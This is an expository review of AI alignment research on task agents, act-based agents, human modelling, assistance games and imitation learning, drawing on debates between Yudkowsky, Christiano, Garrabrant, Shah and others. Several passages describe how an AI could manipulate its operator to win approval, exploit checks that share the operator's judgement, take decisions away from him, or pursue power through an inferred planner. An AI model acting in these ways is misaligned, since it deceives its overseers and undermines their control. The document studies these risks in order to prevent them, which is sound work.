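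Yudkowsky also considered a task agent that relies on its operator to check a plan from ten angles. Suppose the operator has a 30% chance of catching a fault at each check. If the checks are independent, the chance that he misses it every time is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But a predictor that gives the most likely result of each check would predict that he misses it all ten times. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because a person's oversights tend to be correlated, and the real operator would probably also miss a fault that the predicted operator could miss.

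### Values that more data would not settle

Christiano had suggested that a person in the loop contributes abilities the machine lacks, so a machine better than people at everything would not need one. Yudkowsky replied that people also contribute "reflectively consistent degrees of freedom", which are features of an agent's values or reasoning that could be set in several ways, each of which would look right to an agent that had it.

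Yudkowsky wanted people involved in setting an agent's basic values, its response to blackmail, and its handling of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands the agent's wallet and makes an enormous threat that is almost certainly empty. If the stranger threatens 10³⁰ lives and the agent gives him a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being able to carry out the threat, the expected loss is 10¹⁰ lives, and an agent that simply multiplies will hand over its wallet. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal a mistake, yet most people would keep the wallet. Yudkowsky thought people's settings on such matters were preferable, even if the machine is far better at computing answers to well-specified questions.

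This is a good reason not to let an agent set its own directives, but less clearly a reason not to let it predict its operator's. Whether he would give in to a mugger is a fact about him that evidence could reveal. Yudkowsky allowed that complete coverage might be possible, given a molecular-level examination of a programmer's brain and some amount of "mindcrime", meaning the mistreatment of simulated minds. Christiano conceded that predictions "almost but not quite" avoid the problem, because they still depend on the predictor's prior. Two predictors with different priors may fit everything the operator has said and still disagree about his next answer. It is unclear how often predictors given ordinary evidence, such as ratings and conversation, would disagree in this way about something important.

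### Where the exchange stopped

Christiano's general answer was that the errors that could cause a catastrophe are nothing like the ones a sophisticated person might make about someone else. On this view, a prediction that led to the operator's death would look absurd to anyone who knew him.

Yudkowsky did expect early agents to make such predictions. With later agents, he worried more that one would find a deadly proposal and correctly predict that the operator would approve it by mistake. He added that a useful design that never killed anyone except through a factual error would solve the whole problem of friendly AI in principle. In his view, Christiano had not yet presented one. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that a working agent could manage with less human involvement.

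Yudkowsky and Christiano had come fairly close to agreeing on that point. Yudkowsky thought that if a task agent could reliably predict every order it would receive, converting it would take much less work and insight than building it had. But he expected most agents worth building to lack that ability at the most critical moments. He guessed that they disagreed more deeply about tolerance for small faults. He did not think Christiano felt that enough minor-seeming faults add up to "automatic death", whereas he himself compared building a safe machine cleverer than people to building a space shuttle that one seal at the wrong temperature could destroy.

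In his last comment in the thread, Christiano agreed that the two of them differed about the chance of disaster, and he attributed this to their different views on humanity's competence, the speed of AI progress and the nature of the safety problem. He thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research. He did not return to the barrels or the missing remark.

In a separate exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky gave reasons why experiments might not help. If simple learning systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that greater predictive power would fix them. If toy models learnt a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky could object that the test problems were the same as the training problems. He also thought they disagreed about how dangerous it is to use a system that nobody understands on an abstract level. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview,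 still describes many of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky's institute as messy and not yet precise.

### An agent that asks

The task agent's orders have limits in space, time and effort, so the agent can finish them. Once it has painted one car pink, it does not look for ways to make the car pinker. It also needs only enough ability for its task, so its designers can leave out capabilities that would make it more dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite kind of system a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority. Arbital acknowledges that a task agent is still extremely hard to build, and says that choosing one over a sovereign reduces the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

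Yudkowsky would keep side effects small by having the agent avoid affecting things needlessly and report any large effects it expects, so that the operator can check them. He contrasted this with an agent that avoids only what it predicts its operator would consider harmful, and predicts so well that checking is pointless. The cautious agent will avoid some harmless effects and ask some unnecessary questions, but these mistakes mostly waste time. Its designers still have to define impact. Yudkowsky warned that if they do this naively, the agent may rearrange the whole universe to minimise its impact.

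He identified the agent that needs no checking with a sovereign, and gave a probability of more than 50% that a sovereign is much harder to build and to be sure one has built. He also gave some probability to nearly all the difficulty lying in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, in which case the sovereign would be only about 1% harder. These estimates don't quite settle his dispute with Christiano, because the sovereign he described decides for itself what is good in the long term, whereas an act-based agent serves short-term preferences and may well predict that its operator wants it to ask.

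Christiano's practical objection was about human attention. He thought that requiring a person to supply every objective added little safety and turned a system that might be good enough into one "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage". Yudkowsky did not think a task agent would be at a computational disadvantage compared with a sovereign, but that does not account for the operator's time.

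How bad the disadvantage is depends on how often the agent has to ask. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes 2,000 decisions a day and each answer takes a minute. Asking about all of them would take the operator 33 hours a day, but if only one in a hundred has a large enough expected effect to report, he needs 20 minutes. The exponential growth that Christiano feared has a similar condition. If answering one question involves b further decisions by AI advisers, and a fraction q of those need a person, the number of consultations k levels down is

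(b × q)ᵏ

With b = 10 and q = 1, this gives a thousand at the third level, and with q = 0.1 it gives one. In theory, an agent can therefore avoid the explosion by asking selectively, but only if it can tell which decisions to ask about. Asking also helps only when the agent notices that its instructions are ambiguous.

Yudkowsky could also hope that the agent would need to do only a few tasks. Arbital assumes that the users can identify goals that are valuable and "pivotal", meaning that achieving them would change the overall situation. A slow agent would then be more tolerable than it would be for a company whose competitors use agents that never stop to ask. Arbital also warns that an agent that does whatever its users order may tempt them to misuse it for as long as they have it, a risk that Christiano did not stress.

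Every question an agent asks is also an opportunity to influence the person who answers. An agent that scores well when its operator says yes has a reason to look for explanations that get a yes, and detailed knowledge of the operator's psychology would help it find them. Arbital lists this problem among the unsolved problems with task agents. One proposed solution is to keep that knowledge from the agent.

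### The behaviorist genie

Arbital uses the term "behaviorist genie" for a task agent that may understand materials and technology very well but models minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name refers to behaviourist psychologists, who considered it disreputable to discuss what went on inside people's heads. Such an agent might be able to invent new technology while knowing much less about its programmers than they know about each other.

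The restriction is meant to reduce several dangers. An agent that models people poorly is less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and less likely to simulate someone in so much detail that the simulation can suffer. If the agent can't model other powerful AI systems, it can't reason about a distant hostile one and act in response. Limits on modelling its own mind may also make it harder for the agent to improve itself.

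According to Arbital, an agent designed to model people less would, if it can modify itself, need to recognise when a problem was becoming a problem about minds, and then use only approved models. This requires a test that rejects every computation that amounts to a person but allows enough others for the system to work. The system must also recognise when people are involved indirectly, because it may be modelling something they have affected, such as a road or a price. These safeguards must survive the system's changes to itself.

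The second way is to use an AI that does not improve itself and whose algorithms its designers know and monitor. The designers could then approve each new subject that it models, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. But Arbital notes that such an agent might try to set up a new way of modelling people once a second, and each attempt would need a manual check. That would be 86,400 checks a day, far more than the server's operator could manage.

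Arbital acknowledges that the restriction is very severe, because it rules out obvious ways to work out what people mean, even when they give a limited command. Christiano commented that he could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but thought this too unlikely to spend time on while more urgent problems remained.

### The wider case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a broader case for doing more research on safe AI that works without human models, alongside the research that uses them. They use "human models" for anything an AI system learns from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, as well as for imitations of how people think.

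Proponents of this view mainly worry about losing independent checks. They imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking plans with good arguments for them. A plan that looks good probably is good if the system knows only about transport, but a system that also knows what people find convincing may use that knowledge to make its plan look good.

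Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Let half the plans from either system be good, and let every good plan look good to the developers. Suppose that 10% of the bad plans from the system without a human model look good, against 80% of the bad plans from the system with one. Then the probability that a good-looking plan is good is

without a human model: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

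with a human model: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

Developers learn much less from the same check when the system has a human model than when it doesn't. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another. With a human model, there is more mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement that people use to check them. They compare such a system to a student who prepares by studying past tests instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

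Some of the problem remains even without human models. When developers reject a strange plan and adjust the system, they may gradually select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for human approval every time it runs.

They also worry about bugs. If a mistake makes a system pursue an objective without limit, they would prefer that objective to be something abstract, like solving puzzles, because an accurate representation of human values with its sign flipped could be much worse. If a system cares about human values, other actors can also threaten the things it cares about. And a good model of people shows which loopholes they overlook and how they react, so a system with one is close in design to a system that manipulates them.

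Two further hazards depend on how detailed the models are. A model of a person may share whatever makes the person matter morally, so running it carelessly could itself be wrong. Because people are agents, modelling them may also produce unintended agents inside the system, although Kumar and Garrabrant consider the added risk small.

Advocates of this view acknowledge its difficulties. Even with a system that is superb at proving theorems or assembling matter atom by atom, it is not obvious how to bring about a better future without a system that knows what people want. Someone has to turn each useful task into a precise specification that does not mention people, and such specifications usually leave out things that people care about. Some tasks also contain information about people, such as designing a transport system for them to ride on, and even puzzles reveal something about whoever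 set them.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. They therefore recommend deciding early which to do. They also expect a system that learns in computer-generated environments to be much less likely to develop models of people than one that learns from human text and video. The large language models that have since dominated the field learn mostly from human text, so developers have by default chosen the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to encourage.

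### Shah's objections

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript in which Garrabrant defended the idea against Shah. His main reason had changed since 2019, when he stressed that human modelling is close to manipulation. In 2021 he explained that he meant the two are hard to tell apart by looking inside the system. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a very intelligent system that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them in order to manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid all thought about people than to permit only the harmless kind.

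Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, although he was more optimistic about oversight in general. At first he argued that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task and hardly at all on who trains the system. A system for physics would learn little about people even if people trained it, while a system for sales would learn a lot about them whoever trained it.

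Garrabrant pointed out that overseers usually judge how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves, and that these judgements contain information about the overseers. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before. He guessed that judging the process might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten (a number he admitted to making up) but add only about 1% in a sales system.

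This makes it hard to combine less human modelling with more human oversight. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system has to discover how to reason by something like evolution and may end up reasoning in ways nobody understands, but feedback teaches it about its overseers. Garrabrant thought these risks differed enough in kind that researchers should work on both, especially since few were working on the second.

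Shah still preferred oversight. He thought a system that knew only science might be safer while it was somewhat cleverer than people, but a much cleverer one with goals of its own could seek more resources by studying the outside world, discover people there and quickly learn enough to turn on them. A system that people had overseen throughout might at least have learnt to try to help. Garrabrant did not want to rely forever on systems without human models. As a proof of concept, he imagined using such a system to develop brain scanning and powerful computers, and then running simulations of people who could reason about harder questions.

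Steven Byrnes asked during the discussion how an AI that could not deal with people would compete with one that could. Shah agreed that it probably wouldn't, and thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant claimed only that his approach deserved attention, not that it was likely to succeed. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. One reader of Bensinger's transcript suggested, as a compromise, an agent with unlimited ability at physical tasks but no more social understanding than a five-year-old.

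### Why act-based agents are the hardest to fit in

A task agent would still have a task if it lost most of its model of people, but an act-based agent chooses every action by predicting something about a person. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is an accurate learned model of people's yes-or-no approval. An approval-directed agent uses just such a model to choose its actions, and would have no way to choose without it.

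Modelling people less would also remove the protection that Christiano relies on. In his view, an act-based agent refrains from killing its operator because it knows that he would object. But when the operator checks the agent's work, he applies the same judgement that the agent has already predicted, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about independent checks applies fully to this design. The more accurate the prediction, the less the operator learns from finding that he approves. Since Christiano needs accurate prediction to make the agent safe, the same agent cannot satisfy both sides.

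A partial restriction might be possible. A crude predictor of ratings could guide an agent on the server without containing anything like a simulated person, and designers might put it on a list of approved models. It might not be good enough for more demanding work, however.

The server example also shows how far an agent could get without a model of its operator's preferences. Before uploading the old logs to a storage company, a task agent that measures side effects in purely physical terms might report that 200 gigabytes are about to leave the building. It doesn't need to understand why anyone would mind, because its operator can say no. But if it is about to send the firm's salary list to everyone on the staff, the file is only a few kilobytes, so the agent has no reason to ask unless it knows something about people.

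## The view that agents should represent the operator's preferences explicitly

An agent with a record of what its operator probably wants could tell that it should ask about the salary list, however small the file is. Researchers who favour this approach give the agent an explicit model of the operator's preferences and expect that model to guide both the agent's actions and its questions. Narrow value learning, which Christiano counts as act-based, is one version. Another is the assistance game, in which the agent's only purpose is to serve a person whose preferences it does not yet know.

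### Learning from a choice of route

The agent starts with a set of preferences that its operator might have and gives each a probability. It also needs an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, since otherwise it could learn nothing from watching him. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice c is

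P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

U(c) is how much the operator values the result of c, and β is how reliably he picks the better option. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β grows, he comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Say that the operator has to visit a client and takes a cheap, slow route instead of a fast, dear one. The agent is considering two hypotheses, that he values money and that he values time. Under each, the route he prefers is worth 2 to him and the other is worth 0. With β = 1,

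P(cheap | money) = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

P(cheap | time) = e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12

If the agent began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(money | cheap) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88

A second trip by the cheap route would raise this to 0.98. The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0, the agent would stay at 0.5 however often he travelled, and with β = 3 it would reach 0.998 after a single trip.

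Now the agent has to book his next journey. The cheap route has an expected value of 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 and the fast one 0.24. If the agent asks him first, it will certainly get the 2, minus the burden of the interruption. So it should ask if that burden is less than 0.24. After a second cheap trip, this threshold falls to about 0.04. If the stakes were a hundred times higher and the agent were still 88% sure, the threshold would be 24. A task agent needs some way to decide which of its decisions to ask about, and it could use this calculation.

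### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a general theory around this kind of agent. The Berkeley group included Stuart Russell, a well-known advocate of machines that are uncertain about what people want. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward function (a score for states and actions) they are trying to maximise.

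They saw two problems with letting a robot learn a reward function this way and then follow it. A robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, rather than to want them to have coffee. The method also treats the person as an expert going about his business, but a robot doesn't learn much from watching someone make coffee efficiently. It would learn more if the person showed it where the spare coffee is and it asked what the button with the steam symbol is for.

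In their game, an operator and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where aᴴ is the operator's action, aᴿ is the agent's, and θ stands for the operator's preferences. The operator knows θ, and the agent has only a probability distribution over it. Because they share the reward, the operator gains by teaching and the agent gains by learning, without anyone having to program either of them to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. In this setting, then, the explicit preference model contains everything the agent needs from the operator's past behaviour.

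In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the operator and a staple is worth 1 − θ. He makes two items while the agent watches, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, he slightly prefers staples, and working alone he would make two of them, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But an agent that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one that sees a mixed pair will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making the mixed pair therefore loses him 0.02 on his own items but gains him 4.1 on the agent's. An agent that assumed he was working alone would infer from the mixed pair that he valued the two kinds equally. The researchers concluded that designers should expect experienced users to behave like teachers.

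*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that, as a result, the operator's best strategy depends on what the agent currently believes about him. The paper also notes that an agent whose confidence has dropped will typically choose not to act. This caution is much of the approach's appeal. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell agreed that the point was to notice the problems in specifying what one wants, and to have an AI that checks in instead of taking its instructions literally.

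The optimal strategies assume that the two players can agree in advance on how to coordinate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is clearly infeasible with real people, because nobody can program them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) has since offered algorithms with guarantees for repeated games.

An assistance game need not be act-based, because θ can describe the operator's preferences about anything from today's errand to the next century. If θ covers only short-term, instrumental preferences, the agent is a narrow value learner. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a more ambitious idea that circulated before assistance games, which was to use inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover human values, and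 to train an AI to maximise them. People saw many problems with this idea, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were trying to address some of them.

### What the explicit model is supposed to add

Suppose the railway starts selling a few tickets for the fast route at the price of the slow one. The operator has never bought such a ticket, so an agent that copied his past journeys wouldn't buy one either. An agent with the preference model can infer that the ticket suits him whether he values money or time, and it can book one without finding out which. Advocates say the main advantage over copying is that the agent can apply the operator's reasons to a situation he hasn't met, and may find an option he wouldn't have thought of.

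A model of the operator's preferences should also improve the agent's questions. An agent that is unsure only about the operator's preferences on money and time can ask about those, and has no reason to ask about the discounted ticket.

A person can also inspect the model. The operator might see "88% likely to value money" and explain that he took the slow route because it passes through his sister's town, a reason the agent's hypotheses did not include. Without this correction, further trips would have made the agent almost certain that he was frugal, and it might then have booked him the cheapest hotel in the city.

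An agent's model of preferences is harder to inspect when it includes more hypotheses. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on assistance games mostly used about ten possible reward settings or fewer, while its own environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. Nobody can read through a list that long, although an operator could still ask what the agent considers most likely. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes an assistant that tries to increase the person's control over his surroundings instead of inferring a goal, partly because possible goals are numerous and hard to list.

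### Mistakes that look like preferences

Every inference about the route relied on the assumption that the operator tends to choose what he prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what he wants, and a planner p, which turns what he wants into behaviour and includes all his biases. His behaviour, or policy, is then

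π = p(R)

The agent sees only the operator's behaviour, π, and not the reward function R or the planner that turns R into behaviour. Every possible reward function is compatible with π, because a planner could ignore R and always output π. This is true even if the agent can already predict everything the operator will do. Whatever such an agent does on the operator's behalf, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

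The traveller shows how this works. Here are three accounts of him, the second of which gives β a negative value.

| What he wants | How he chooses | Chance of the cheap route |
|---|---|---|
| To save money | Tends to pick the better option (β = 1) | 0.88 |
| To save time | Tends to pick the worse option (β = −1) | 0.88 |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the cheap route by reflex | 1 |

A man who wants to save money and a man who wants to save time but keeps failing behave identically, so even a thousand journeys would not change how likely the agent considers one relative to the other. Yet the agent should book the cheap route for the first man and the fast route for the second.

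Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual scientific preference for simpler theories doesn't rule out absurd accounts of what an operator wants, such as that he reliably does the opposite of what he wants. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Since any compatible pair generates the operator's behaviour, no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour, such as one in which the operator wants nothing and just acts as he does. Negating both halves of a sensible pair also makes the program only slightly longer, and the new pair describes an operator who wants the reverse and always acts against it.

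They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible account has to include many facts about bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also require that the programs be written in a "reasonable" language, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open question.

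Asking the operator what he wants doesn't get around the theorem, because his answers are behaviour too. The agent still has to assume that he knows what he wants and reports it truthfully. Examining how he reasons might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want to win and be judging her chances by her cards, or want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging her chances by his confident manner. Her call fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them if somebody could tell what each step was about.

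But people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which they call "normative assumptions". One example is that β is positive. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will let a machine work out the rest. Their result therefore rules out discovering what people want from behaviour and a bias towards simple explanations alone. It is a much smaller problem for a designer who is willing to build in some common-sense assumptions about people, though those assumptions have to be right.

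A result in an appendix to the same paper seems more worrying for the operator. If an agent believes that the operator is bad at pursuing what he wants, it can raise its expected score by taking decisions away from him. It could even gain by making him want something easier to provide, if it assigns a small probability to the theory that his preferences after the change are the ones that count. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism does not yet include ideas such as self-determination. An approval-directed agent would be less prone to this problem, because the operator would object to the takeover whether or not he was rational.

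### Why more data would not be enough

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes all practical obstacles, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

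Christiano argues that an agent can perform as well as a human expert by predicting what the expert would do and doing the same. To perform better, it must know which parts of the expert's behaviour were mistakes. More accurate prediction won't identify those mistakes, because a perfect predictor reproduces them too. He therefore regards the model of human error as "the main affair" rather than a detail to add later.

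The traveller may take the slow route because he likes to save money, or because he has always taken it and never looked up the fare for the fast one. If it is only a habit, a good assistant should tell him about the fast route. An agent could predict his bookings perfectly and still not know whether to tell him.

Most of the models of human error that Christiano knew of amounted to random noise. He doubted that describing realistically how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He also suspected that the question of what the human brain is optimising may have no good answer. The most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which people don't want an assistant to pursue on their behalf.

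Other researchers have tried to improve the error model. In an interview with AXRP (2020), Shah described an attempt to learn people's biases with deep learning, because specifying them all by hand seemed hard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that, without some limit on the kinds of error people make, the system isn't guaranteed to learn the right ones. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues supply such a limit in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. This assumption lets a machine recognise what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails.

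That helps with people who know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that inference can also fail when people are still learning what they want. Someone in a new city may take the slow route on Monday and the fast one on Tuesday to see which he likes. An agent that treated each trip as evidence of a settled preference would draw false conclusions from both.

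### Whether preferences are the right thing to represent

The objections so far are about whether an agent could find the operator's utility function, assuming the operator has one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a utility function describes what people value. They call the usual approach "preferentist", meaning that it treats preferences as an adequate account of human values and treats satisfying those preferences as the aim of both rational choice and AI alignment.

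One difficulty is that people may hold values that they can't measure on a single scale. Suppose the server's operator has to choose between keeping a dead colleague's recordings and freeing space so that a report goes out on time, and he prefers neither to the other. If he were indifferent, a slight improvement to one option, such as sending the report an hour earlier, should settle the choice, but it may well not. A single utility number for each option can't represent this state of mind, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

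Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people often have no ready preference and construct one from reasons. The operator probably has no stored preference about uploading logs to an outside company. He would work one out from ideas such as confidentiality and what he owes his employer, and he might reach a different answer next year or in another job. An agent that knew his past rankings but nothing about these ideas would have trouble predicting his answer.

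"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected, rather than one user's preferences. Such an assistant would keep salaries confidential because a good assistant does, even if its operator's past choices suggested otherwise. It would need to know a good deal about the norms of its job and less about the operator, though it would still have to find out what the operator wanted done on a particular day.

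This is a stronger objection to utility functions than to explicit models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend alternatives such as utilities with several separate components, or with a range in place of a single number, and a designer could put either into an inspectable preference model. They present their paper as a broad review, not a decisive argument on any one point. They also accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and choosing a train is probably one of those tasks.

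### The reply that short-term preferences need less

Christiano doubts goal inference but has not given up on learning what people want. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* argues that most of the difficulty comes from ambitious aims, such as learning a person's preferences about the distant future. To learn those, an agent needs the person's views on which kinds of creatures matter, how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and unforeseen technologies. People are unsure about these questions and answer even simple ones inconsistently. Christiano thinks that in many such cases there may be no single thing that a person wants.

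An agent that learns only narrow preferences can avoid most of this. A person driving from one place to another behaves fairly rationally, so a simple model of his errors is approximately right. Where his preferences are inconsistent, the agent only needs to do as well as he would and make improvements that people reliably recognise as such. Christiano did not think the same methods would work for designing a city or running a company.

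Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to short-term preferences, such as which train to take, as well as to preferences about humanity's future. But the extra assumptions needed to infer preferences are safer in the short-term case. Hardly anyone would dispute that travellers tend to pick routes they like, and if the agent gets a traveller's preference wrong, the traveller will notice when the ticket arrives. In population ethics, people disagree about what would even count as a mistake, and the operator may not live to see the result.

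Christiano recognises a drawback to this reply. A sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, but an assistant that only corrects errors its operator would recognise won't use that ability. He suggests that the assistant could be useful in other ways. People have some clear instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better, and staying in control of their AI systems. A narrow value learner could use its full abilities to pursue these goals and leave the final purposes to people. It could also help them deliberate by catching errors that run against what they are trying to do at each step. If it has correctly learnt that its operator wants to stay in control, it will count taking decisions away from the operator as a loss, even if it judges those decisions to be bad.

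This depends heavily on the concept of "meaningful control". Christiano acknowledges that the agent must learn a robust idea of it, but he thinks the agent can do so without settling questions on which people's intuitions conflict or judging cases radically unlike those in its training. However, a powerful machine that gathers resources ingeniously is taking on a much larger task than fixing a bug, and a slightly wrong idea of control has many more chances to matter. Christiano answers that the agent can keep collecting data and asking questions as circumstances change.

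The narrow approach also gives up part of what made an explicit model attractive. The server's operator would immediately recognise compressing the old logs as an improvement. If the agent concluded that the firm should not run its own servers, it would need a much better theory of how he makes mistakes, and his surprise would not show whether that theory was wrong.

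## Does accurate imitation require a model of the operator's mind?

An imitation-based agent only has to predict what its operator would do. It doesn't have to distinguish his preferences from his mistakes, because it copies both. Prediction is easy without a model of his mind when he has faced the same situation many times, but in new situations a good prediction may depend on what he is trying to do and what he believes.

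### What the algorithms contain

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which engineers have used since the late 1980s to teach cars to steer from recordings of human drivers. The learner gets a list of situations and the action the person took in each. It then adjusts the parameters φ of its policy π to make those actions as probable as possible:

choose the φ that maximises Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; φ)

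Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. If the operator met an amber light 100 times and stopped 90 times, the policy ends up with a 90% chance of stopping. The policy is an act predictor, and the method doesn't give it a destination or any preferences.

Small errors can lead a clone into situations that its operator never got into. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each decision, it has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 decisions. A driving clone may then be halfway onto the verge, where it has no recordings to copy, so further mistakes become more likely.

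Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to give the agent an explicit model of the operator's preferences to plan with, though other preferences may fit the recordings equally well.

Adversarial imitation, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier to distinguish the operator's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to fool the classifier. If the classifier sees equal amounts of both, its best estimate that an action came from the operator is

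D(s, a) = p_operator(s, a) / (p_operator(s, a) + p_agent(s, a))

When the agent matches the operator exactly, the classifier's output, D, is ½ everywhere. The classifier then gives every action the same score, so it cannot serve as a reward in a new environment. The agent has learnt to behave like the operator, but the method has not recovered what he was trying to achieve.

Even a component called a reward function may not represent what anyone wants. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. A classifier learns to separate the expert's strategy from every strategy the agent has tried, and the agent searches for a new one that the classifier labels as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function but stress that it need not be the true one. Christiano notes that their agent never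 outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk that the classifier can measure.

### The closed bridge

Imagine that the operator drives to his office over an old bridge every morning, which takes 20 minutes. He could also take a tunnel (30 minutes) or a ferry (55 minutes), but he never has. One morning the bridge is closed.

A behavioural clone trained only on the operator's journeys will head for the bridge. Its behaviour at the barrier is more or less arbitrary, because it has no recordings of him there. An agent that has inferred that he wants to reach the office quickly can look at a map and take the tunnel instead.

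But the agent has to infer the right purpose, and its method may prevent this. *BC-IRL* (2023) explains that the common maximum-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning raises the reward along the demonstrated path. This separates expert behaviour from other behaviour but gives no meaningful reward to places off the path. An agent trained this way might value being on the bridge rather than getting to the office, which would make it no better than the clone.

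Copying can also generalise if the recordings are more varied. A clone trained on thousands of drivers, some of whom met closed roads, could learn to follow diversion signs until it reached a familiar street. It would do this without inferring anything about this operator.

Some methods fall in between. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes agents that first predict what should happen next and then infer an action that would bring it about. These agents can learn effective policies from far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning needs. In the bridge example, such an agent might predict that the car will soon be across the river and look for a way to get it there. It would have a model of the operator's destination but not of the operator's reasons for going there.

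### Why a good copy may contain a planner

The argument so far leaves open what a large neural network learns when it is trained only to copy accurately. Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?* reports the common observation that the simplest way to represent a policy is often as a goal and a model of the world. Listing the operator's turns at forty junctions in every kind of traffic would take a long table, but "get to the office quickly" and a map would reproduce most of them. A learner with enough data and a bias towards short descriptions should find the goal and the map. Christiano's *Against mimicry* adds that a planning algorithm might help to predict which plan a person will follow. If so, a learner does better by modelling the process behind the data than by memorising habits.

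The AI researcher David Krueger thought this could be dangerous. His argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* has three steps:

1. A flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity should recover roughly the planning behind the decisions it imitates.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore carry out a planning process that does not share human aims and that seeks power or resources as a means to its own.

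Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited period, and an imitator that infers the same kind of planning without the limit.

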